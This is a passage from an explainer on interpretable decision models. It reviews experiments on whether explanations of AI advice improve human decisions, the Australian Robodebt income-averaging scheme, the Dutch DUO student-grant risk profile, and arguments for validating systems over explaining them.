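A clear-box model makes it easier for a lender to defend its reasons if an applicant disputes them. The lender can show a court the scorecard, the applicant's points and the averages it compared them with, and anyone can repeat the subtraction. With a black box, the lender also has to defend the explanation method, probably with expert witnesses on both sides. This gives cautious lenders an incentive to choose readable models, but its strength depends on how likely someone is to check the reasons.

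Rudin proposed two stronger duties: to use a clear box whenever one is as accurate as the black box, or at least to report how accurate a clear box would be. SR 26-2 comes close to the second because it suggests comparing a model with others as a form of validation. A bank that included a good scorecard in that comparison would know how much accuracy its black box adds, but the guidance doesn't require the bank to tell anyone else.

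## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

The duty to give reasons is useful only if someone can act on them. A loan officer might use them to overrule the software, or a refused applicant to challenge the bank. Researchers have run dozens of experiments on whether people can use such reasons, mostly with participants in the loan officer's position.

When a model recommends refusing a loan, an explanation could help the loan officer understand the model better and predict what it will do. It could also increase his trust in the model, help him make more correct decisions with it, or help the applicant dispute or reverse the refusal. These effects do not always occur together. In several experiments, explanations improved people's understanding of a model or increased their trust in it without improving their decisions.

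### Predicting a model and correcting it

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 people in four experiments to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and practically the same predictions. The researchers varied only how they presented the model, which used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some people saw its weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only the predicted price.

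In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. Those with a model guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. People with the clear two-feature model guessed its predictions most accurately, so they understood it better. But they followed it no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box did. Following it more closely would have helped them, since on ordinary apartments the model alone was more accurate than the people using it.

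The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it much too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see this in the formula still stayed closer to the model's price than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, found the same result.

The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, people priced every apartment before they saw the model, and the clear model's disadvantage disappeared. In the fourth, some people saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People with the clear model were again worse at correcting the price when they saw no warning. The warning helped both groups, and there was no significant difference between the groups that saw it.

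The researchers could design these odd apartments because they had read the formula and noticed how much a bathroom added to the predicted price. The clear box therefore helped people who studied it beforehand, much as the readable pneumonia model helped doctors find the asthma rule, but it hindered people who looked at it while judging one case after another. This suggests that a bank should have some staff search the scorecard for faults and should warn loan officers when an application is unusual. However, the participants were online workers who used the model for a few minutes, and a loan officer who has used the same scorecard for years may not find it distracting.

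### More trust is not always better

Explanations can make people more satisfied with a system. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes an experiment in which 118 non-experts each saw one of three kinds of explanation. Counterfactual explanations scored higher than LIME and another attribution method on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review that covers 20 papers on explanations, found that explanations increased trust in some studies but slowed people down or left trust unchanged in others. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites similarly mixed results for clinicians, whose trust can fall if an explanation is confusing.

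Greater trust is only an improvement if the system deserves it. If the software is right in a share p of cases, then

joint accuracy = p × (share of right advice accepted) + (1 − p) × (share of wrong advice corrected)

Suppose the bank's software is right 80% of the time, and the loan officer accepts 90% of its right advice and corrects 40% of its wrong advice. Together they are right in 72% + 8% = 80% of cases. If the bank adds explanations, and he then accepts 95% of the right advice but corrects only 20% of the wrong advice, they are still right in 76% + 4% = 80% of cases. He trusts the software more, so fewer applicants suffer from his mistakes but more suffer from the software's.

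### Advice that is sometimes wrong

Many early experiments found that explanations made people more accurate, but the software in them was usually much more accurate than the people. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists several examples. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time when they used the software with explanations. The software alone was right 87% of the time, so leaving the people out would have given better results. In a task like this, anything that persuades people to accept more of the software's advice will raise their accuracy, even a bad explanation.

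A study can have the same weakness if it tests only correct advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explained advice, but all the advice in the study was correct, and the paper acknowledges that wrong advice could have a different effect.

Bansal and colleagues tested explanations on cases chosen so that the software was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the software 84%. People who saw the software's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Accuracy was 88% when the words that had most influenced the answer were highlighted. Explanations, even those written by a person, did not make people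 significantly more accurate than the software's confidence did in any of the three tasks.

Explaining only the software's preferred answer made people more accurate on the beer reviews and LSAT questions when the software was right, and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, the same explanations helped people when the software was wrong. Most people could see those mistakes without help, and the researchers think people may have learned to ignore the software.

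Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the two most likely answers whenever the software was unsure. People then agreed less often with the answers it was unsure about, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. They may have become suspicious of the advice without knowing the right answer. People still liked the help. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw a human-written version of these explanations found the software useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

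### Clinicians and a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations protect professionals from a model that is systematically wrong. They gave 457 US hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. The clinicians first diagnosed two patients without a model, then three with advice from an ordinary model and three with advice from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations.

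| Help | Change from the unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations were heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe one biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant signs of age, such as low bone density. A clinician could in principle have noticed that bones have nothing to do with pneumonia, but Jabbour points out in the same article that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating".

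With the biased model, clinicians scored 2.3 points higher when they saw explanations, a difference that was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so explanations may have helped somewhat. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians about 4 points worse off than with no model.

### Combining the results

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles on tasks where people choose between fixed answers. People using software with explanations performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, a moderate effect, but only 0.09 standard deviations better than people using the same kind of software without explanations. In Bansal and colleagues' beer task, where the standard deviation of people's accuracy was 5 or 6 percentage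 points, a difference of 0.09 would be about half a percentage point.

Even this estimate may be too high, because the effect was larger in studies with a higher risk of bias, for example from poor randomization or selective reporting. It was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk and 0.05 in those with the lowest, which is not significantly different from zero. Haag also found no significant difference between attributions (0.11), similar cases (0.07) and counterfactuals (−0.02), so a bank can't expect to solve the problem by switching from one type of explanation to another.

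Results for medical images are similar. In a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions. It rose to 88.5% when they also saw explanations, but this further increase was not significant. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a review of heatmap experiments, also found that the details of the explanation mattered surprisingly little, while the AI's accuracy mattered a great deal.

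Explanations may help more when people also get feedback on their decisions. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed 74 studies and noted whether participants were told the correct answer after each case. Only 10 studies included such feedback. In studies with explanations but no feedback, people using AI did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.3 standard deviations better, although the range of uncertainty includes zero. People may need to see a system fail several times before they can tell a good explanation from a bad one.

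None of the 74 studies randomly varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies could account for this result. Bansal and colleagues gave all participants feedback and still found no gain from explanations. Feedback is also hard to arrange for loans, because a bank must wait months or years to learn whether a borrower repaid and never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

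### Explanations written by language models

A language model can turn a list of attributions into ordinary sentences, or generate its own answer with supporting arguments. These explanations are easier to read, but so far they have not reliably improved decisions.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict from a table of facts whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied predictions that were right roughly 70% of the time. Some people saw only the prediction, while others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People with explanations followed the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They also received feedback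 after every case, but this was not enough to make the explanations useful.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation. Twenty-seven people tried to find the missing piece in a series of visual patterns. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, which was either a heatmap or text from a language model. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but rose when they saw the explanation.

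Explanations helped radiologists more. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 real cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those with no AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. A list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, was much less helpful. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists adopted it in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with about 30% for a wrong diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

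Part of the benefit may come from better advice rather than better explanations. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it did not. The step-by-step format still did better after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but it had no significant advantage on the cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong. That comparison leaves out the cases where the format changed the advice, so neither analysis can show how much the explanations themselves helped.

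These experiments used language models that were more than a year old by December 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but people may find the remaining ones harder to spot. The participants also could not ask the model questions, as they could in a real conversation. *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that would let doctors do this. In its example, one model makes a diabetes prediction, and a language model explains the prediction only if it agrees. The two models were right 71% and 75% of the time and agreed in 82% of cases. This means that in about 22% of the cases where they agreed, both would be wrong, and a doctor would see two models supporting the same mistake. The study tested the models but not whether doctors made better decisions with them.

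### Why people accept bad advice

Overload can account for the apartment experiments, where a warning removed the problem, but it accounts less well for people who become more confident in a wrong answer after reading a short, fluent explanation. They may be treating the existence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. Bansal and colleagues cite psychological research in which people agreed with human explanations even when these were wrong. Spitzer and colleagues also found that the correctness of an explanation had little effect on whether radiologists followed the advice.

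Another possibility is that people are saving effort. Checking an explanation takes time, and if the software is usually right, busy people may reasonably skip it. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with 731 people solving mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve alone but the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced it. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that people simply can't resist an AI's confident answers.

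### When an answer is cheap to check

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2023 that an explanation helps a person outperform an AI only if it makes the AI's answer easier to verify. If an AI proposes a route through a maze, a person can trace it and see whether it runs into a wall. Highlighted words in a review show what the software relied on, but the person still has to read the whole review to judge whether it is positive.

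Cohen and colleagues' experiment with LSAT questions fits this argument. They chose questions that the AI answered correctly 60% of the time and gave 80 people different kinds of help:

| Help | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With a probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
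| With ChatGPT's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On LSAT questions, ChatGPT's explanations helped people accept right answers and correct wrong ones, and these people did better than the AI alone. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an argument against the text. This is much harder when an explanation describes a visual pattern in words.

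The evidence is still thin. Only 20 people received each kind of help, and those who saw ChatGPT's explanations still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected. The researchers did not measure how much checking people did. The experts' explanations, taken from Bansal and colleagues' study, should also have been easy to check but helped much less, perhaps because that study limited them to two sentences. A longer argument may give the reader more steps to check.

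If the argument is right, explanations can do only part of what banks want. A loan officer who reads "missed payment" can check the file to see whether the payment was really late, but he can't check whether the applicant will default. A radiologist is in a better position, since the scan may show the feature that the explanation mentions. In fact-checking, a person can read the underlying evidence. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports that people found an AI fact-checker's explanations especially helpful when its advice was correct or highly confident. But a highly confident answer can be wrong, so they would still need to read the evidence.

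### What refused applicants do with reasons

Unlike the loan officer, the refused applicant doesn't have to decide whether to follow the software's advice. A reason can also be much easier for her to check. She may know immediately that she never missed the payment listed in her file, whereas he would have to investigate. A plain reason could therefore help her even if it doesn't make his decisions more accurate. Haag's result for counterfactuals doesn't contradict this, because it comes from people who were judging cases, not people affected by a decision.

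There is much less evidence about people in her position, and most of it concerns whether decisions seem fair. In 2023 Mireia Yurrita and colleagues asked 267 people about imaginary loan decisions. Explanations made people feel better informed, and a way to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight made a difference. In 2018 Reuben Binns and colleagues ran three experiments on loans, insurance and other decisions. They found that the style of explanation affected judgements of fairness mainly when people could compare several styles, which real applicants usually can't do because they get only one letter.

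The people in these experiments had not been refused a loan themselves. A decision that seems fair can also still be wrong. *The ethics of non-explainable artificial intelligence (2025)*, an overview for nurses, suggests that patients may accept an AI's recommendation more readily if a nurse can explain it. That helps patients if the recommendation is right, but if it is wrong, the explanation may discourage them from objecting.

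Some evidence suggests that explanations help people without specialist training understand health information. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a study of radiology reports, lay people's final judgements matched the experts' more often when the AI's answers came with explanations. But reading a report correctly does not mean that someone can get a hospital to change a decision.

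A bank could test the effects of its refusal letters by randomly sending applicants different versions. One might list the main reasons, another might add a counterfactual, and a third might include all the data the bank used. The bank could then count how many people reported errors, how many of those errors it corrected, and how many people later got a loan and repaid it. Asking applicants whether they understood the letter would not be enough. An applicant may understand that the bank refused her because its records wrongly show a missed payment, but this will not help her unless somebody at the bank has the authority to correct the record and reconsider her application.

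## Can a system be fully open to view and still be wrong?

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used a calculation that anyone can do by hand to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people. Many of them owed nothing. The government kept using the calculation for more than two years after a leading barrister publicly explained what was wrong with it.

The scheme, usually called Robodebt, looked for people who had received too much in social security benefits. While on benefit, people reported their earnings every fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report by the federal agency that investigates corruption, describes how the scheme compared the two:

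1. Take the person's income for the tax year.
2. Spread it evenly over the year's fortnights.
3. For each fortnight on benefit, compare this average with the earnings the person reported.
4. If the average is higher, ask the person to prove that they did not under-report.
5. If they don't prove it, demand repayment of part of the benefit.

This rule was what Rystrøm and colleagues call a hand-coded system. No part of it came from machine learning, and a person could follow every step.

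### Dividing a year by 26

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the tax year on benefit. She earns nothing while on benefit and truthfully reports zero income. In this simplified example, the first $150 a person earns each fortnight doesn't affect their benefit, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents.

| Fortnights | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings | Supposed overpayment |
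|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 13, in work | $2,000 each | $1,000 each | none, because she received no benefit |
| 14 to 26, on benefit | $0 | $1,000 each | (1,000 − 150) × 0.5 = $425 each |

The government would demand 13 × $425 = $5,525, although she owes nothing.

Her tax record, her own reports and the arithmetic are all correct. The mistake is the assumption that she earned the same amount every fortnight. The method works for people who did. Someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight while on benefit and reported none of it really would owe $425 for each fortnight. If officials had tested the rule only on people with steady wages, they would have found no errors.

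But many people on benefits do not have steady wages. *Debt by design* (Whiteford, 2021) reports that in 2018, pay varied from one pay period to the next for about a quarter of Australian employees and for 51% of casual workers. The benefit system had encouraged part-time and irregular work for decades. Students were also at risk, because many claimed benefits for only part of the tax year.

One former student learned she supposedly owed just over $3,200 when the government took her tax refund of about $1,700. After she went to court, the benefits agency asked her employers for their records and reduced the debt to $1.48.

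### What the investigations found

According to the summary of the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, roughly $4,100 each. It collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of these people may have been overpaid, but averaging alone could not prove it. The government agreed to withdraw the debts, refund the money and pay a further $112 million to settle a class action.

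A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), later found that the scheme did not calculate income as the Social Security Act required, that its results were often inaccurate, and that its demands caused suffering. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The inquiry also uncovered new evidence about what officials had known, which led to a second settlement. In June 2026 a Federal Court of Australia judge approved another $475 million in compensation in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The judgment refers to many documented deaths connected to Robodebt demands. SBS reports that about 125,000 people had registered for the settlement.

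The rule was simple enough that people who knew the law could see the problem without technical help. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled five times that the agency could not enforce a debt based only on annual income. That July the barrister Peter Hanks described the scheme's unlawful features in a public speech. The scheme continued, and in September the government did not renew Carney's membership of the tribunal.

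However, the people who had to approve or review the rule could not always see it. The Royal Commission found that the proposal ministers approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which concluded that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four. One of the two, Mark Withnell, had misled officials of another department while they prepared the proposal. The other, Serena Wilson, had misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, in 2017. In April of that year, the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law.

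The public had trouble getting information about Robodebt too. The rule was readable, but the government did not always let people read it. In 2019 the department told the Senate that the number of people whose income it had averaged was "not readily available". According to Whiteford, it later emerged that nearly 70% of the debts involved averaging for at least part of the period.

### Three criteria for choosing students

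A Dutch system for checking student grants used an even shorter rule, but its main fault was harder to see. Students who live away from their parents receive about €2,000 a year more than those who live at home, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*, so some register at a false address. From 2012 to 2023 the education agency, DUO, used a risk profile to help decide which students to check. DataGuidance describes its three criteria:

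- Education: students on vocational courses got a higher risk score than those at colleges and universities.
- Age: younger students got a higher score.
- Distance: students who lived closer to their parents got a higher score.

Each criterion may seem reasonable. For example, a student registered at an aunt's house in the next street may never have left home. The profile did not use family origin as a criterion, but it still led to unequal treatment of students with a non-European migration background. According to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), this went unnoticed for more than ten years and affected more than 350,000 students.

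Officials visited almost 27,000 students and accused almost 10,000 of fraud (DutchNews.nl, 2024). Journalists asked 32 lawyers about the accused students they had represented, and 97% of the 376 cases involved students from ethnic minorities. Students who hire a lawyer may not be typical of all those DUO checked, but the figure was high enough to justify further investigation.

Investigators at first had no reliable figures on students' migration backgrounds, so they relied on surnames and estimates. The national statistics office later supplied data to Algorithm Audit, a foundation that advises on the use of algorithms. The results suggested that the bias was even stronger than people had thought, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). Algorithm Audit's study, *DUO CUB*, used group statistics on more than 300,000 students from 2014 to 2022.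 It attributed the profile's bias to the education and distance criteria, and found that the bias grew when staff selected students for checks by hand.

The Dutch data protection authority concluded in November 2024 that DUO had broken the GDPR. The government had already apologized, and that month it set aside €61 million to compensate students.

### How a neutral rule picks out a group

Suppose a profile flags 400 of every 1,000 students in group A, because many of them attend vocational courses near their parents' homes, but only 160 of every 1,000 in group B. If 5% of the flagged students in each group have given a false address, inspectors who visit them all will find 20 cheats and 380 honest students in group A, and 8 cheats and 152 honest students in group B. Inspectors who remember only the cheats they caught may think that group A cheats two and a half times as often, although the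 rate among the students they visited was 5% in both groups. DUO developed its profile partly from its investigators' experience, which can include false impressions like this.

Criteria like these are proxies for a group that the rule does not name. Readers can sometimes spot a proxy by thinking about who will meet each criterion. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that denies benefits to anyone unemployed for more than six months, which could discriminate against women who have taken maternity leave. A reader of the DUO profile might suspect a problem but could not tell how large it was without data on students' backgrounds.

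An agency can check for proxies by comparing how often the system selects people from different groups. If it does not record ethnicity, it can ask a statistics office to match the data and return only totals, which protects individual students' privacy. The comparison should also cover the whole process, because an audit of the DUO profile alone would have missed the bias that staff added.

The agency should also visit some students at random. More than a third of DUO's visits led to an accusation, but an accusation is not proof, and the figure doesn't show how many cheats random visits would have found. Random visits would provide that baseline and show whether flagged students from different groups cheat more often. Some honest students would be visited, but the burden would at least fall on everyone equally.

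Removing a proxy can be harder in a short model. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that a model with limited complexity can most easily reach acceptable accuracy by fitting the majority and ignoring minorities or unusual cases. For example, a one-line rule about distance from parents may work for students who moved to another city but be unfair to those who rent a room in their home town. The developers could add an exception, but every exception makes the rule longer and harder to read.

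### Checking the facts and the law

An agency can check a system's facts only by comparing them with an independent source. The Australian department could have drawn a random sample of its supposed debts and asked the employers for payroll records. If one debt in five was false, a sample of 200 would have contained about 40 false ones. The department had often collected such records before Robodebt, and did so again when the former student took it to court. But the Ombudsman noted in 2017 that the department had not estimated how much money it would wrongly recover.

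A rule's measured accuracy depends on what its results are compared with. If the department had counted a debt as correct whenever the person paid it, the rule would have looked accurate, because many people paid without disputing the demand. Some could no longer get pay records from as far back as 2010. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that officials document the assumptions and data behind such proposals and give them to the finance department to test.

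A statistical test cannot establish whether the law allows an agency to use a rule. That takes a legal opinion, and someone with the power to stop the project has to read it. The commission therefore recommended that every new budget proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, and that any legal advice on this go to the ministers considering the proposal.

Lawyers can also miss problems with a system's purpose. Pursuit's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* blames a political culture that saw welfare recipients as potential cheats and the benefits budget as a source of savings. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) cites evidence to the inquiry that welfare fraud was "miniscule". Recovering real overpayments is legitimate, but the government announced savings of $1.7 billion before it had good evidence that people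 owed that much.

### Predicting a problem and solving it

An agency may know all its facts are true and still draw the wrong conclusion about what to do. Suppose a job centre has a scorecard that accurately predicts which people will stay unemployed, and it gives places on a training course to those with the highest risk. These invented figures show how many of every 100 people find work within six months:

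| Risk of long unemployment | Without the course | With the course | Extra people in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 22 | 2 |
| Medium | 50 | 65 | 15 |

The scorecard ranks people correctly, but the centre would help far more of them by offering the places to the medium-risk group. Nobody could learn this from the points, because they predict who will struggle, not who will benefit from the course. The pneumonia model that associated asthma with a lower risk of death had the same limitation.

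The best check is a randomized trial. If there are more applicants than places, the centre can hold a lottery within each risk group and compare winners with losers. When a lottery is impossible, the centre can compare people who score just above and just below a published cut-off. These people are usually similar, so a difference in their later outcomes is probably an effect of the course. This works only if people cannot adjust their scores to land on the side they prefer, and the result may not apply to people far from the cut-off.

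### When the population changes

A model can also be right when an agency introduces it and go wrong later, a problem called drift. A bank may have built its scorecard from the records of borrowers in a strong economy. In a recession, people with the same records may default more often, but the scorecard still gives them the same points. Robodebt's income averaging would also cause more false debts if more people moved into casual work. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission's observation that the scheme was extremely rigid, because the coded rules stayed in place until a person changed them.

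Lenders often watch for changes in who applies with the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

The sum covers all the bands of a feature or score. Suppose that 50% of past applicants had low credit use, 30% medium and 20% high, and the shares among current applicants are 30%, 30% and 40%. The index is 0.10 + 0 + 0.14 = 0.24. By a common rule of thumb, lenders investigate when the index is above 0.1 and consider rebuilding the model when it is above 0.25.

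The index would stay at zero, however, if the same kinds of people applied but more of them lost their jobs after getting a loan. To detect that, the bank has to compare predicted and actual defaults in each score band. The full results take months or years, though the number of borrowers who miss their first payment gives an early warning.

Medicine has similar problems, but developers often don't plan for them. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that only 9.0% of the documents for AI devices approved in the United States included a study to monitor the device after release.

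### The case for testing instead of explaining

Random samples, comparisons between groups, trials and monitoring all work on black boxes too. Some researchers therefore think that validation matters more than explanation.

The philosopher Alex John London made this argument for medicine in 2019. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) sets out his reasons before replying to them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before they knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century though its mechanism is still uncertain. London argues that people who are ill care more about whether a treatment works than whether their doctor knows why. A general preference for simple models is "a lethal prejudice" if a less accurate model puts patients at risk and its simplicity brings them no compensating benefit.

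London also pointed out that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong. For example, people with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The reasoning was easy to follow, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, published in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients who took one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

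In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam warned in *The Lancet Digital Health* of the "false hope" of current explanation methods in health care. A heatmap may highlight the part of an X-ray where a doctor would look for pneumonia without showing whether the model responded to signs of infection, the outline of the heart or some medically meaningless detail. A doctor who sees the right area highlighted may assume that the model used it for the right reason. They recommended thorough validation instead, though they thought explanation methods could still help developers and auditors find faults. Their criticism applies to post-hoc explanations of individual cases but not to readable scorecards, while London's argument applies to both.

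Konrad and colleagues extend the case to credit, employment and criminal justice. They compare AI systems to surgeons, whom hospitals allow to operate without a theory of how their brains work. Surgeons have to pass examinations, hospitals monitor their results, patients can sue, and regulators can withdraw their licences. The paper proposes six conditions for using an AI system:

- The developer has defined what the system is for, and people use it only for that.
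- Somebody can check its outputs independently.
- Somebody monitors it for failures and drift.
- A named organization or person is responsible for it.
- People affected by its decisions can get reasons and appeal.
- There are set conditions for restricting or withdrawing it.

Each condition scores 1 if the system meets it and 0 if it does not, and the overall result is the lowest of the six scores, so high accuracy can't make up for having no appeals. This is sensible, but the scores depend heavily on documents. Australia had a tribunal and an Ombudsman, so Robodebt might have passed on appeals, even though the department carried on after losing them. It would probably have failed on monitoring and withdrawal, unless officials had written a plan for each. The proposal is also untested, so nobody knows whether it would prevent such failures.

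### What good test results leave out

The comparison with medicines sets a higher standard than most AI systems meet. Researchers test a drug by giving it to some patients and not to others, and recording what happens. They often test a diagnostic model only by comparing its answers with past records. Hatherley and colleagues object that greater accuracy may not lead to better health, since that also depends on how doctors and patients respond to the model. This is a strong objection to relying on accuracy figures alone, but a trial of the whole system, including the doctors, would answer it even if nobody could read the model.

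They also argue that doctors may refuse to use a black box, so patients could benefit more from a less accurate model that doctors accept. This is a practical reason to build readable models, but a weak one if doctors are wrong to refuse, because good trial results might persuade them. Doctors also may not use the readable model well, since people given an explanation often miss visible errors.

A more serious problem is that tests can miss errors on cases that are rare or absent in the test data. If a condition affects one person in 1,000, a random test group of 2,000 patients will include two people with the condition on average, and about one such group in seven will include none. The model could be wrong about every patient with the condition and still get an excellent result. A larger test helps with rare conditions, but not with a new disease or a change in how hospitals record their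 data.

With a clear box, an expert can work out what the model would do in a case that no test has included. For example, anyone can calculate by hand that the toy credit formula can give an impossible risk of −0.50, even if no applicant has ever had the score that produces it. But the expert has to think of the case first, and a test can reveal errors that nobody expected, so neither method can replace the other.

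Good average results also do little to help a person respond to a particular decision. Suppose the Australian department had used a black box to send 433,000 demands, and 99% of them were correct. About 4,330 people would have received a false one. The accuracy figure wouldn't help a woman show that her demand was false, and officials might even use it against her. But if the department told her that it had divided her annual income by 26, she could reply that she had been out of work for half the year.

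London's argument is less convincing in such a case. A patient and a doctor normally want the same result, and the patient can refuse the treatment. Robodebt took money from people who often could not afford to lose it. In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia held that the state must have a proper legal basis for a debt before claiming it from citizens. The government could not have met that duty by showing that most of its other claims were correct. Some members of the public seem to draw a similar distinction. Hatherley and colleagues cite a citizen-jury study in which people were less likely to value interpretability over accuracy in health care than in other settings.

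The Royal Commission recommended that government departments describe their automated decision systems in plain language, make the rules available to independent experts and offer a clear way to have a decision reviewed. It also proposed a public body to audit the systems for technical faults, fairness and bias. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, argues that the reforms better protect individual rights but do little about the deeper causes of such schemes. His own rulings in 2017 had shown the limits of individual appeals, because the department kept sending other people demands based on the same average.

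## What can still be explained when a system has many parts?

Robodebt's rule fits in a sentence, but other decision systems are far larger, even when a person can read every line of them. A decision tree can have a thousand branches, and a weighted sum can have 500 features.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates understanding a whole model from understanding its parts. A model is simulatable if a person can take it all in at once and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, number and calculation makes sense by itself. The toy credit formula is both, but a large clear-box system may be only decomposable.

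A decision tree in which each applicant answers ten yes-or-no questions can contain up to 1,023 different questions and 1,024 outcomes. A loan officer can trace one applicant's path in a minute or two, but will probably never notice if a second missed payment counts in people's favour on another branch. A weighted sum with 500 features takes about 83 minutes to check by hand, at ten seconds per feature. It is easier to understand than the tree in one respect, because the sign of each weight shows the direction of that feature's effect for every applicant. But a refusal letter that gives four reasons leaves out 496 features, whose small contributions may add up to more than those of the four listed.

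Software can find some of the faults that readers miss. A computer can make all 523,776 comparisons between pairs of outcomes in the tree almost instantly, so the bank can establish for certain whether an extra missed payment ever helps. A large neural network has no list of outcomes short enough to check this way.

Lipton concludes that no type of model is interpretable by nature, and that a compact neural network could be more transparent than an unwieldy list of rules. Researchers who want a readable model therefore limit its size as well as choosing a suitable type. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, caps the depth of its decision trees so that a person can still work through them by hand.

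### One refusal in five steps

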